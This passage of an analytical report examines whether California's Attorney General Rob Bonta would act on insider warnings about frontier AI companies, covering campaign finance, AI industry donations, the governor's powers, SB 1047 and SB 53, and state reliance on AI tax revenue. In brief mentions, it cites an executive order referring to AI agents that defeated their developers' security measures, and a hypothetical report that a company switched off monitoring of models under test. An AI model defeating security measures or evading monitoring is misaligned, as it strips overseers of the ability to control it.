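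Most of Bonta's 50-odd suits against the Trump administration, however, carried little political risk, because they pleased voters who were going to re-elect him anyway. A better test of his willingness to take risks came on 3 December 2026, when he announced that he would not defend the death penalty in court. KQED's *Bonta Says California's Death Penalty Is Unconstitutional, Won't Defend It* describes his response to a lawsuit by civil rights groups and the state public defender over racial disparities in sentencing. He agreed with their conclusions and asked the court to order his own office to seek only life without parole in cases that qualify for death. California voters had refused to abolish the death penalty in 2012 and 2016, so his position went against what a majority had said it wanted.

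It looks like the act of someone who no longer needs voters to give him another term, but if Bonta's seat was so safe, he could have said the same thing in October. Perhaps he still preferred not to risk annoying voters before an election, even one he was sure to win. Perhaps the court's schedule and Newsom's efforts to commute death sentences before leaving office decided the date. Bonta also filed the OpenAI suit after the election, 13 days later, and the date alone doesn't show whether the election affected his timing in either case.

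Bonta's position on the death penalty also carries a different kind of risk from an AI case. It may be unpopular with the electorate as a whole, but it is popular with civil rights groups and many Democratic activists, and it doesn't require his office to beat a rich company at trial. It shows that he will go against the general electorate when his allies approve, but an insider's warning about a frontier AI company may have no organized group supporting it.

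Because his seat is safe, November voters probably don't push Bonta toward or away from acting against frontier AI companies. He had little to lose with voters before the election and has even less now that he can't run for the office again. His decisions can therefore depend more on his own beliefs, his lawyers' view of the evidence and the people whose support he would need for another job.

### The voters in a later primary

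Those people are a much smaller group than the 8.6 million who voted for him. In 2026 Bonta was the only Democrat in his primary, so he didn't have to compete for the party's supporters. An open race for governor or senator would be very different. KQED reported in January that a large number of Democrats were splitting the vote in the governor's race, and that the June primary might in effect choose the next governor. In a crowded primary, a candidate can advance with a fairly small share of the vote, and a union endorsement or a few large donors can decide who advances.

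Many of the usual interest groups already support Bonta. His 2026 backers include the state's labor federation, the nurses' association, SEIU California, the Teamsters, the Sierra Club, Planned Parenthood's California affiliates and several gun-control groups. Some of them have their own reasons to want him to be tougher on AI. The labor federation, for example, has lobbied for limits on how employers use it. Technology donors may push for a softer approach. Both kinds of pressure would matter more to a candidate in a crowded primary than to an incumbent with a 31-point lead.

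These groups are more likely to reward a case that fits what they already work on. A lawsuit over automated firing would appeal strongly to a union, and one over chatbots and children would appeal to parents' groups. They have much less reason to reward action on a secret report that a company had switched off its monitoring of models under test, since they may never hear of it and it may not concern their members. An engineer could make sure they hear of it by telling a union or an advocacy group as well as the Attorney General. But SB 53's special protection for reports of danger doesn't cover telling either one, so the engineer would take a greater personal risk to give the Attorney General a political reason to act.

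## Can the industry's political money reach the Attorney General?

Technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on California's legislative races in 2026, but almost nothing on the race for Attorney General. Their money could still affect the office, because companies can give to the national associations that help elect attorneys general, pay for causes an official favors, or spend against an official who later runs for another office. An ambitious Attorney General can anticipate that opposition even if no one mentions it.

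### What the law allows

An individual or a company can give a candidate for Attorney General up to $9,800 per election, according to *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings* by the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), California's campaign finance regulator. The primary and the general election count separately, so a donor can give up to $19,600 over a campaign, about 0.6 per cent of the $3.37 million Bonta had raised by 9 October 2026. The limit for governor is four times as high, at $39,200, and the heads of Y Combinator and Snap each gave Xavier Becerra that amount, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech billionaires line up behind Xavier Becerra in California governor race* (2026).

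The table combines the FPPC's limits with those in a client memo by the law firm Buchalter (2025). Small contributor committees pool small sums from many people, often union members.

| Donor | Recipient | Limit in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, company or political committee | Candidate for Attorney General | $9,800 per election |
| Small contributor committee | Candidate for Attorney General | $19,600 per election |
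| Political party | Candidate for Attorney General | None |
| Any donor | Party account that supports state candidates | $49,000 a year |
| Any donor | Committee that gives to state candidates | $9,100 a year |
| Any donor | Independent expenditure committee | None |

The last row matters most for a rich company because an independent expenditure committee can spend any amount on advertising for or against a candidate, though it can't coordinate with one.

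California has a stricter rule for donors with business before a government agency, but it doesn't cover the Attorney General. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 84308*, an official who is deciding on a company's license, permit or contract generally can't accept more than $500 from that company until 12 months after the decision. FPPC's *Pay-to-Play Limits and Prohibitions (Section 84308)* explains that the rule aims to stop applicants from believing they must donate to get what they want. But the section exempts "constitutional officers", and a regulation, FPPC's *Officers and Agencies Under Government Code Section 84308*, lists the Attorney General as one of them. Removing the exemption wouldn't change much for AI enforcement, because an investigation or a lawsuit is not a decision about a license, permit or contract.

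A city council member voting on a permit for an AI company's data center can't take $600 from the company, but the Attorney General can take $19,600 from the same company while deciding whether to sue it. Bribery is still a crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove that someone traded the decision for the donation.

### AI money in the race between Bonta and Gates

AI companies made little use of this freedom in 2026. CalMatters' *Direct Contributions* lists the 100 largest donors to each candidate in state filings up to 28 July. Unions dominate Bonta's list, and police associations and individuals dominate Michael Gates's. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are on neither list. The smallest total is $9,000 on Bonta's list and $2,500 on Gates's, so a company that had given either candidate the maximum for even one election would appear.

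The most obvious AI donation to Bonta was $19,600 from a committee sponsored by Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors regulation. The payments company Stripe gave $10,000, and a company called Eirene AI gave $9,800. CalMatters doesn't list employers, so individual donors are harder to identify. Jan Leike and William Saunders, who gave $19,600 each, have the same names as two former OpenAI safety researchers. Ronald Conway, who gave $17,100, has the same name as the founder of SV Angel, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. Palmer Luckey, who gave Gates $9,800, has the same name as the founder of the defense technology company Anduril. These may or may not be the same people.

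The donations to Bonta named here total $95,700, about 3.5 per cent of what he had raised by then. Most of the $95,700 came from people or groups who want AI companies to be more careful. Other donors on the list may also work in technology, so the true share could be higher.

One filing does link Bonta's campaign to an executive at a frontier AI company. Transparency USA's *Contribution Details* records that Michel Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, provided $803 in catering for a fundraiser in November 2025. The sum is trivial, but a fundraiser gives guests a chance to talk to the candidate, which may be more valuable to them than the sum suggests.

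Outside groups had spent only about $23,000 on the Attorney General's race by July, all of it in support of Bonta, and CalMatters' *Direct Contributions to Candidates* (2026) shows no increase by 9 October. The money came from labor, progressive and local political groups, and none came directly from an AI company. FPPC's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, shows no committee that raised $1 million or more specifically for the Attorney General's race, although it shows one for the insurance commissioner's race.

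The companies may care who holds the office even though they didn't spend millions against Bonta. He was almost certain to win, so the spending would probably only have annoyed the person who decides whether to investigate them.

### The money that went to the Legislature

Technology money went mainly to races where it could change the result. According to San Jose Inside's *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (2026), much of the $50 million went to help moderate Democrats beat more progressive, union-backed opponents. Grow California, funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. California Leads, funded mainly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million. Together they accounted for 30 per cent of all independent spending on legislative races in a record year.

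Ada Briceño's campaign for the Assembly shows what this spending can do to a candidate. Briceño is a labor leader who had the state party's endorsement, and in April her campaign's own polls showed her well ahead of her nearest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido. Over the next eight weeks, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting Pulido, with most of the money coming from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. That was about three times what Bonta's whole statewide campaign had raised by October. Pulido advanced from the primary and won the seat. Briceño "absolutely" blames the money. Losing candidates have a motive to blame outside spending, but it is hard to believe that $9.2 million had no effect in a single Assembly district.

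Almost all the candidates these groups favored won in November, although several Republicans backed by California Leads lost. That success rate makes the groups look slightly more effective than they were, because it excludes candidates who lost in the June primary. KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results* reported that most of the industry's preferred candidates, in races up and down the ballot, fell short in that primary. The groups also picked many Democrats in a very good year for Democrats. The number of business-backed Democrats entering the Legislature, at least nine, may be a more useful figure.

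Legislators write the laws that the Attorney General enforces and approve the office's budget, though they can't order the office to drop a case. An industry with more allies in the Legislature may therefore face weaker laws and an office with fewer lawyers to enforce them. Meta has said it wants to elect candidates who "support and defend the American tech industry", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). The company spent nearly $30 million on California politics in 2025.

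AI companies have also funded ballot measure campaigns. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $500,000 to support Proposition 1, a housing bond, and FPPC's *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot* shows that OpenAI gave $10 million to a measure that didn't qualify. The Attorney General writes the official title and summary of every citizens' initiative, and a few words in them can lose a campaign many votes. A company planning an initiative therefore has another reason to stay on good terms with the office.

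### Money on both sides nationally

The industry did worse in the rest of the country. Fortune (2026) reported in June that AI companies had gained very little from their spending across 35 elections. After the November elections, the AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favoring safety rules had done well.

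This doesn't contradict the California result. Grow California and California Leads worked mainly in legislative races that few voters follow closely, often between two Democrats. They also promoted business-friendly candidates generally, and a voter could like a moderate Democrat without having a view on AI. Some of the national groups started fights over AI regulation itself, which gave their opponents an issue to campaign on.

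The best-known of those fights was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored an AI safety law and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose funders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $8 million against him. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that three other AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million supporting him. Bores came a close second in the primary despite the larger sum spent on his behalf, but the attack made him much better known.

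A politician who angers AI companies may gain well-funded supporters as well as opponents. Public First Action, the largest group in favor of regulation, had raised $80 million by June. In California, it gave $3.5 million to a group backing Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and ran for Congress in 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The tracker also shows that each side spent about $1 million directly on the state's other congressional races.

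However, half of Public First Action's $80 million came from Anthropic. The group might well support an Attorney General who pursued OpenAI or Meta, but supporting one who acted on a warning from inside Anthropic would be more awkward. Guardrails Alliance, a newer group, gets some of its money from current and former OpenAI employees, but it is far smaller and spent only $285,000 on the Bores race.

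### The attorneys general associations

The biggest AI companies are not on the list of Bonta's main donors, but several of them fund the Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA), which raises money for the party's candidates across the country. DAGA and its counterpart, the Republican Attorneys General Association (RAGA), can accept far larger gifts than a California candidate can. *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026) uses the two associations' tax disclosures to show that technology companies developing AI had given them more than $2 million since the start of 2025. The table shows the gifts that Moore itemizes, up to June 2026.

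| Company | To DAGA | To RAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $300,000 | At least $250,000 |
| Amazon | $280,000 | At least $125,000 |
| Meta | $205,000 | $200,000 |
| OpenAI | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| xAI | $25,000 | None listed |
| Anthropic | None listed | $250,000 |

Google, Meta and Amazon each gave the same amount to both associations in the second quarter of 2026. Equal gifts make more sense as a way to be on friendly terms with whoever holds the office than as an attempt to help one party win.

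The timing of some other gifts looks worse. OpenAI first gave to DAGA in April 2025, six months before Bonta accepted its restructuring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Bonta in December 2025 to block a law on training data. In January 2026 Bonta announced an investigation into sexual deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot, Grok, and in May xAI gave DAGA $25,000, its first gift to either association. The gift is strange because DAGA helps elect the person xAI was suing, but $25,000 is a small sum for xAI, and DAGA has many members besides Bonta. Moore found donations but no evidence that anyone received a favor.

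DAGA also had little reason to spend money on Bonta's safe seat, and it doesn't appear among his reported outside supporters. Donors probably value the association for the contact it gives them with many attorneys general. But it hasn't simply done what the industry would like, since in December 2025 it announced a consumer protection working group whose scope included technology.

Individual attorneys general in both parties have also acted against donors. OpenAI gave RAGA $75,000 in May 2025, and Florida's Republican attorney general sued the company 13 months later. The same month, New York's Democratic attorney general led a group of states that subpoenaed it. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, after it had given DAGA $200,000. Donations don't buy immunity, although nobody can say whether some of these cases would have been brought sooner or been tougher without them.

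### Payments at an official's request

California officials can also ask a company to give money to a charity or public program, which is called a behested payment. The law doesn't cap these payments, but officials have to report them once a single source has given $5,000 in a year. Even when the money helps a good cause, it can leave the official grateful to the donor. CalMatters' profile of Bonta groups behested payments with gifts and travel as payments that encourage a working relationship between official and donor.

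Bonta has been criticized for raising money from companies, while he was in the Assembly, for causes that included a nonprofit run by his wife, Mia Bonta. Campaign totals leave out these behested payments, so the small amount of AI money in his 2026 campaign accounts doesn't show whether AI companies have made any. A skeptical voter would need to check the behested payment reports separately.

### Does money change what an attorney general does?

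The best-known evidence is Eric Lipton's 2014 New York Times article, *Lobbyists, Bearing Gifts, Pursue Attorneys General*. It draws on thousands of emails and other records to show how lawyers and lobbyists courted attorneys general through campaign donations and company-funded conferences. In one case, a lawyer for the maker of the drink 5-Hour Energy asked Missouri's attorney general, Chris Koster, about his office's part in an investigation of the company, and the office then withdrew from the investigation.

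That case shows the advantage of access, since the lawyer got to speak to Koster in person and someone with a complaint about the drink could not easily have done so. But it doesn't show whether donations made a difference, because Koster might have listened to a well-connected lawyer who had never given any money. This kind of investigation also focuses on the most striking cases, so it can't show how common they are.

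There is better evidence that donations buy access, though it comes from Congress. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that was asking 191 congressional offices for meetings. They randomly chose which offices were told that the people attending were donors. Those offices made senior people available three to four times as often as the others. The experiment didn't measure what happened after the meetings, so it doesn't show that anyone changed a decision. But access matters when an insider raises a warning, because the company's lawyers may be able to argue to the Attorney General in person that the engineer is mistaken, while the engineer deals with a hotline.

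An effect on enforcement itself is much harder to measure. Companies often donate because an attorney general has started to investigate them. More than half of the $2 million that Moore counted arrived within a few months in 2026, when attorneys general were already pursuing AI companies. A simple comparison might therefore show that donors face more enforcement than other companies, even if each donation bought a little leniency.

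Wiedemann's study of close elections, which found some signs of leniency, partly avoids this problem. Luck largely decides who wins a nearly tied race, so companies that supported the winner should otherwise be similar to those that supported the loser. But Bonta's race was not close, and companies that give equal amounts to both parties' associations don't fit into either group.

### The threat of future spending

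A company can also influence an official just by being able to spend money later. This may be the industry's strongest form of pressure on an Attorney General. It is also the hardest to study, because when it works, the official decides that a case isn't worth the trouble, and no filing records it.

Wealthy people in technology have shown they will spend heavily when they feel threatened. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had given nothing in California elections for more than 15 years. When a union proposed a tax on billionaires, he contributed $85 million in about seven months (Hase, 2026, *Silicon Valley Donors Poured $194M Into California Politics*). That is 25 times what Bonta's campaign had raised by October. Leading the Future has also entered races for state executive office. For example, it pledged $5 million to support a candidate for governor of Florida.

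The threat to Bonta depends on whether he runs for another office. In a crowded primary for governor or senator, a few million dollars of attack ads could hurt him, as Briceño says they hurt her. But supporters of regulation might help him, and the attacks might bring him publicity, as they did for Bores. A politician who wanted to avoid all risk would probably still leave AI companies alone. Bonta's suit against OpenAI suggests that the threat does not always stop him, at least after a public incident and with the election behind him.

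The people who might succeed him have more to fear from the industry's money. The 2030 race for Attorney General will have no incumbent and may have several plausible Democrats, roughly the conditions in which technology money did well in the 2026 legislative primaries. The winner could inherit any AI case still in court, including the one against OpenAI, and would be free to settle it. A company that expects better treatment from the next Attorney General therefore has a reason to prolong a case and to spend money on that race.

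## Can the governor hold the Attorney General back?

A company that can't win over the Attorney General might turn to the governor. The governor signs or vetoes the laws that the Attorney General enforces, proposes the budget for the Attorney General's office and is usually the most powerful figure in the state party. But the governor can't fire the Attorney General and probably can't order him to drop a case against a private company.

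### What the constitution allows

Article V of the state constitution makes the Attorney General "the chief law officer of the State", but "subject to the powers and duties of the Governor". This wording suggests that the governor outranks the Attorney General, and the California Supreme Court gave that reading some support in 1981, in *People ex rel. Deukmejian v. Brown*. Attorney General George Deukmejian had tried to sue Governor Jerry Brown over a law on collective bargaining for state employees, after Deukmejian's own lawyers had advised a state board about the same dispute. The court blocked the suit, holding that a lawyer can't advise a client and then sue that client over the same matter. It added that when the two officials disagree about how to carry out the law, the governor decides what the public interest requires.

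Read broadly, that would let a governor overrule Rob Bonta on OpenAI, but the 1981 case was about an Attorney General suing the government he represents, and an AI company is not his client. The constitution also gives the Attorney General his own duty to see that state laws are "uniformly and adequately enforced". A governor who ordered him to drop a case would probably have to defend the order in court while openly taking the company's side, and that embarrassment may protect the Attorney General more than the legal text does.

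The governor's other formal powers over the office are weak. Only impeachment or a recall election can remove an Attorney General, and the governor controls neither. The Legislature can let a governor reorganize state departments, but not those run by elected officers. The governor can demand information from other executive officers about their duties, so he could ask Bonta how many warnings about AI his office has received. But it isn't clear how much Bonta would have to reveal about a confidential investigation. If the office falls vacant, the governor nominates a replacement and both houses of the Legislature vote on the nominee. Bonta first got the job this way in 2021, when Xavier Becerra left to join the federal government.

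### A lawyer the governor could fire

A dispute at another state agency shows why this independence matters. In 2021 California's civil rights department, whose director the governor appoints, sued the video game company Activision Blizzard over sex discrimination and harassment. In April 2022 Governor Gavin Newsom's administration dismissed the department's chief counsel, Janette Wipper. Her deputy, Melanie Proctor, resigned in protest. Proctor told colleagues that the governor's office had repeatedly demanded advance notice of the department's legal strategy, and that its interference had come to match the interests of Activision's lawyers. Newsom's office called the accusation categorically false. The department continued the case and settled it in December 2023 for about $54 million.

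Nobody has proved that Newsom's office tried to help Activision, and the settlement counts somewhat against the idea. Still, his administration removed the lawyer in charge in the middle of a case, which it could not have done to Bonta or any of the eight lawyers listed with him on the OpenAI complaint.

Newsom has also publicly encouraged Bonta to act. He called for the investigation of xAI's chatbot that Bonta announced in January 2026. Later that month he asked Bonta's department to determine whether TikTok was breaking state law by suppressing posts critical of President Trump. Both requests were politically easy for a Democrat with national ambitions, because Elon Musk controls xAI and TikTok's new American owners include allies of Trump. They are weak evidence of what Newsom would have wanted if the target had been a company he was on good terms with.

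There is no similar well-known accusation that a California governor pressed an Attorney General to go easy on a technology company. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a private phone call leaves no public record.

### The veto of SB 1047

A governor can restrain the Attorney General more quietly by vetoing a bill that the Attorney General would have enforced. SB 1047, the AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. The Attorney General could have sued when a violation caused serious harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. For violations that caused such harm, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations.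 The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum for a first violation would usually have been at least $10 million.

Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and he worried that it could curtail innovation. But he wrote that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Carnegie California noted that he affirmed the bill's safety objectives and promised to keep working with the Legislature.

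Newsom seems to have objected less to singling out the largest developers than to the burden SB 1047 would have put on them. His argument that large models are too narrow a target would support a broader law, but a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models.

### What changed in SB 53

SB 53 came out of a group of experts that Newsom convened after the veto. The group favored transparency and evidence, and a commentary in Tech Policy Press complained that its final recommendations "stop one step short of guardrails". The Legislature then weakened the bill further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written days before the final votes, lists the cuts, several of which directly reduced what the Attorney General can do.

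The top penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so fewer people can safely warn the Attorney General's office. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given the office evidence that didn't come from the company. They also exempted false statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which gives companies another defense.

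A less noticed change moved some influence from the Attorney General to the governor. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General write regulations to adjust which developers the law covers. In the final version, the Department of Technology, part of the governor's administration, sends the Legislature recommended changes each year. An Attorney General who thinks the law misses a dangerous company now has to wait for the Legislature to amend it.

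According to the committee, legislators made the cuts "to address opposition concerns", which doesn't show that Newsom demanded any of them as a condition of signing. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. But Newsom had already vetoed one AI bill by the same author, Scott Wiener, who had good reason to write one that Newsom would accept, so Newsom could have shaped the bill without asking for anything. In announcing his signature, the Governor of California (2025) promised that the law would "boost innovation and protect public safety".

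### Does "industry-friendly" still fit Newsom?

Newsom's other decisions on AI also look mixed. In October 2025 he signed a law requiring some safeguards for companion chatbots, but vetoed a stricter bill on chatbots for children and a bill that would have limited employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers. In September 2026 he signed 13 bills about protecting children from technology and two on outside scrutiny of AI. The table shows how his main decisions on AI affected the Attorney General.

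| Date | Newsom's decision | Effect on the Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Vetoed SB 1047 | Lost a law with large penalties and mandatory audits |
| September 2025 | Signed SB 53 | Gained sole power to seek penalties of up to $1 million |
| October 2025 | Vetoed the stricter bill on children's chatbots | Lost another law to enforce |
| September 2026 | Signed SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent verifiers and AI auditors | May get better outside evidence |
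| September 2026 | Ordered agencies to speed up oversight and study shutdown powers | No new power |
| November 2026 | Recommended mandatory standards and emergency shutdowns | No new power unless the Legislature acts |

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed in 2024, including its "kill switch". In calling for tougher oversight, the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. Newsom also boasted in the order that 32 of the top 50 private AI companies were based in California, a figure he had used in his veto message to help explain why he was being careful with the industry.

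He went further on 18 November, a few days after Bonta sued OpenAI, when he released recommendations that the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under these proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The proposals go well beyond SB 53, and in some respects beyond SB 1047.

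"Industry-friendly" therefore described Newsom fairly well in 2024, but it doesn't describe what he is asking for now. It still fits much of what he has put into law on frontier AI, because his strongest proposals are recommendations made less than seven weeks before leaving office. He gets credit for proposing them, but his successor will have to deal with the companies over them.

Newsom may have sincerely changed his mind as the danger became more visible. National politics may have mattered too. In a May column, *Newsom Is Trying to Have It Both Ways on AI*, Smith (2026) described him as walking a fine line on AI while preparing for a probable presidential campaign. The column appeared two months before the Hugging Face incident, so some of the political pressure came before the incident. Walters (2026), in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California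 politics*, wrote that politicians getting tougher on AI still depended on the industry's stock gains to support the state budget.

Newsom doesn't seem to have tried to slow Bonta down during these months. Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* on 30 September that the Attorney General's team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. By then the governor was publicly warning about the same kind of danger, so Bonta could sue OpenAI without defying him. It is unknown what Bonta would have done if Newsom had still sounded as he did in 2024.

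### Money, incident reports and future jobs

A governor can also use the budget to affect enforcement without changing any law. He must propose a budget by 10 January each year, and he can reduce or strike out individual items in the one the Legislature passes unless two-thirds of each house votes to override him. This is a clumsy way to stop one lawsuit, because a cut large enough to hamper eight lawyers' work would probably also hurt the office's cases against the Trump administration, which any Democratic governor wants to win.

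The budget works better for encouraging cases than for holding them back. In February 2025, after calling a special session, Newsom signed a bill giving the Department of Justice $25 million for legal fights with the federal government. A governor who wanted more AI cases could pay for a team of engineers and lawyers in the same way. One who didn't want them could leave such a team out of the budget, and few people would notice. Its absence would matter when an insider came forward with a warning, because the office needs someone who can tell whether the technical claim is right.

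The governor also controls some of the information, because he appoints the head of the Office of Emergency Services. Under SB 53, that office receives companies' reports of critical safety incidents and large developers' confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It may pass incident reports to other state agencies, but the act doesn't require it to. If it is slow or afraid to share them, the Attorney General might not learn that a company's own report supports what an employee has told him. But he can still subpoena the company, and a covered employee can write to him directly, so the governor's appointees can't block the employee's warning.

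A governor's personal influence is harder to assess. An endorsement from Becerra could help Bonta in a crowded primary for another office. The governor can also fill a vacant US Senate seat, as Newsom has done twice, and chooses judges for the state's appellate courts. Bonta therefore has something to gain by staying on good terms with the governor.

The governor needs the Attorney General too. Bonta's lawyers represent most of the governor's agencies in court, and Bonta sits on the three-member commission that confirms the governor's nominees to the appellate courts. A public fight over one AI company would make both jobs harder. The two men will most likely try not to surprise each other, which could delay a risky case or soften a press release without anyone ordering it.

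### Becerra's caution and his new donors

On 18 September, the day of Newsom's order, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, had committed to firm AI safety policies, including two requirements Newsom had called for that day.

By then Becerra had gained some wealthy supporters in technology. Silicon Valley donors had first backed Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, who finished sixth in the June primary despite $15 million in support. *After tough primary loss, some Silicon Valley donors regroup to back Becerra* (Pho, 2026) reports that Garry Tan of Y Combinator and Evan Spiegel of Snap each gave Becerra the maximum donation on 26 June. The venture capitalist Ron Conway and several family members gave more than $235,000 after the primary, about as much as six people could legally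 give for one election.

Becerra's refusal to commit in September doesn't show that the donations influenced him, because he was avoiding commitments on almost everything. CalMatters noted that he also wouldn't say how many homes he planned to build, though he agreed that the state needed more. The donors also had a simpler reason to give, since people who want to talk to a governor often give to the likely winner. Rich Robinson, a political strategist quoted by Pho, explained the change as "Xavier is gonna be the winner". Tan said that the technology sector would "continue to grow politically and continue to contribute", so Becerra can expect more of this money if he runs again in 2030.

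Xavier Becerra's campaign platform, *Artificial Intelligence*, makes promises to both the industry and supporters of regulation. He promised guardrails "with industry at the table", through a process that would include companies' input without being "captured by it". He offered data center developers better permitting programs and more certainty about policy. He also promised that the state would "actively enforce" its existing AI safety requirements. He can't keep that last promise alone, because only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. Becerra would have to persuade Bonta, fund more of Bonta's work or get the Legislature to give new powers to an agency that the governor controls.

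### What Becerra has said since the election

Becerra became much more specific after he won. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a press release that collects reactions to Newsom's November report, Becerra calls the report "a starting point that I will build on". He wrote that companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and that, starting in January, he would move quickly with the Legislature to pass "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority".

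This is a bigger commitment than Becerra was willing to make in September, and he made it after taking the technology donors' money. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised the report in the same press release but noted that it leaves the Legislature to decide who chooses and pays the independent verifiers. A company that can choose its own verifier still has a good deal of influence over the verifier's findings. Decisions like this will show more about Becerra's attitude to the industry than his statement does.

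An early test may be the decision whether to call a special session of the Legislature, which would let new AI laws take effect sooner. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reported on 1 December that Newsom planned another executive order the following week to help agencies prepare for AI bills that four lawmakers had drafted. A new Legislature takes office on 7 December, so Becerra is more likely than Newsom to decide whether to call the session. Becerra's spokesperson did not immediately respond to Wolffe.

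Becerra doesn't seem to have commented publicly on Bonta's suit against OpenAI. His remark about companies grading their own safety fits the state's case, but it was about new legislation. He may think that a governor shouldn't comment on a case in court, or he may want to keep his options open with the company. Either way, he hasn't given Bonta any public reason to drop the suit. Kuang expects him to largely continue Newsom's policies, though in a less ambitious style.

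### Could a cautious governor make the Attorney General bolder?

A governor who goes easy on AI companies might leave more room for an Attorney General to act. Unions, parents' groups and safety advocates who lose a fight over a bill can take their complaints to the Attorney General, who can use existing laws without the governor's signature. An ambitious Attorney General would also stand out more if the governor was doing little. Newsom's 2024 veto left Bonta with the Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance law and his power over charities, and he has since used all three in dealing with OpenAI.

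The timing of Bonta's choices gives this theory little support. He accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when Newsom was still fairly gentle with the industry, and sued the company in November 2026, when Newsom was calling for shutdown powers. If Bonta had been filling a gap that the governor left, the tougher action should have come first. His record fits better with an Attorney General who moves in the same direction as the governor. But two decisions are very little evidence, and the Hugging Face incident probably pushed both men the same way.

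A strict governor could also make it easier for an Attorney General to do nothing. Bonta's office currently has no obvious government authority to which it could refer a hotline call about AI. If Becerra creates an agency with the power to inspect a model and shut it down, that agency would be the natural place to send a safety engineer's warning, and it might act faster than any court. But the governor would control it, and an Attorney General who wanted to avoid a fight could refer the warning there and leave the decision to someone the governor can fire.

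## Does reliance on AI tax revenue discourage enforcement?

Governors and legislators have a financial reason to want AI companies to do well in California, because taxes on AI wealth now help pay for the state's schools, health care and prisons. The Attorney General doesn't write the budget, but his office depends on it. A company under investigation can also threaten to move its jobs, and the taxes its employees pay, to another state.

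### How AI wealth becomes state revenue

Most AI tax revenue comes from people who work for AI companies or own their shares, and much less comes from the companies' profits. In *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, put California's personal income tax revenue at $152.4 billion in the 2025–26 fiscal year and its corporation tax revenue at $45.3 billion. An AI company that spends more than it earns may owe little corporation tax while its staff pay a lot of income tax.

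When an engineer receives part of her pay in shares, California taxes their value that day as ordinary income, like her salary, and her employer withholds tax on it. If the shares rise and she later sells them, she also pays tax on the gain. Higher share prices therefore bring in more tax both from new stock pay and from sales of shares that employees already own.

At a company that is still private, some employees owe tax on their stock pay only when the company first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), so one IPO can produce several years' worth of tax at once. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* that the state may get less than it hoped because some stock pay becomes taxable before the IPO, some employees have already sold shares privately, and very rich owners can borrow against their shares instead of selling them.

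California also relies on the top 1 per cent of earners for nearly half of its income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025), and their incomes rise and fall with the stock market. In *Revenue Estimates* (2026), the governor's Department of Finance estimated that Californians' capital gains more than doubled from $131 billion in 2023 to $287 billion in 2025, the highest total for any year except 2021.

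### How much of it comes from AI

No official figure separates AI tax revenue from other tax revenue. The published estimates measure different things and partly overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The table uses figures from Bloomberg Government and the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026).

| Estimate | Published | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
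| About $11 billion | November 2025 | Extra tax collections from the rise in AI stocks |
| $25 billion | May 2026 | Increase in forecast revenue over three fiscal years, mostly from AI enthusiasm and the related stock market boom |
| About $14 billion a year | December 2026 | Tax withheld on stock pay at ten large California technology companies |
| About $1 billion | December 2026 | One-time tax withheld on stock pay at Anthropic's IPO |

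The $14 billion is the most useful figure because it recurs every year and comes from identifiable companies. CalMatters (2026) reported that it makes up about 13 per cent of the income tax that California employers withhold, up from about 10 per cent in 2025.

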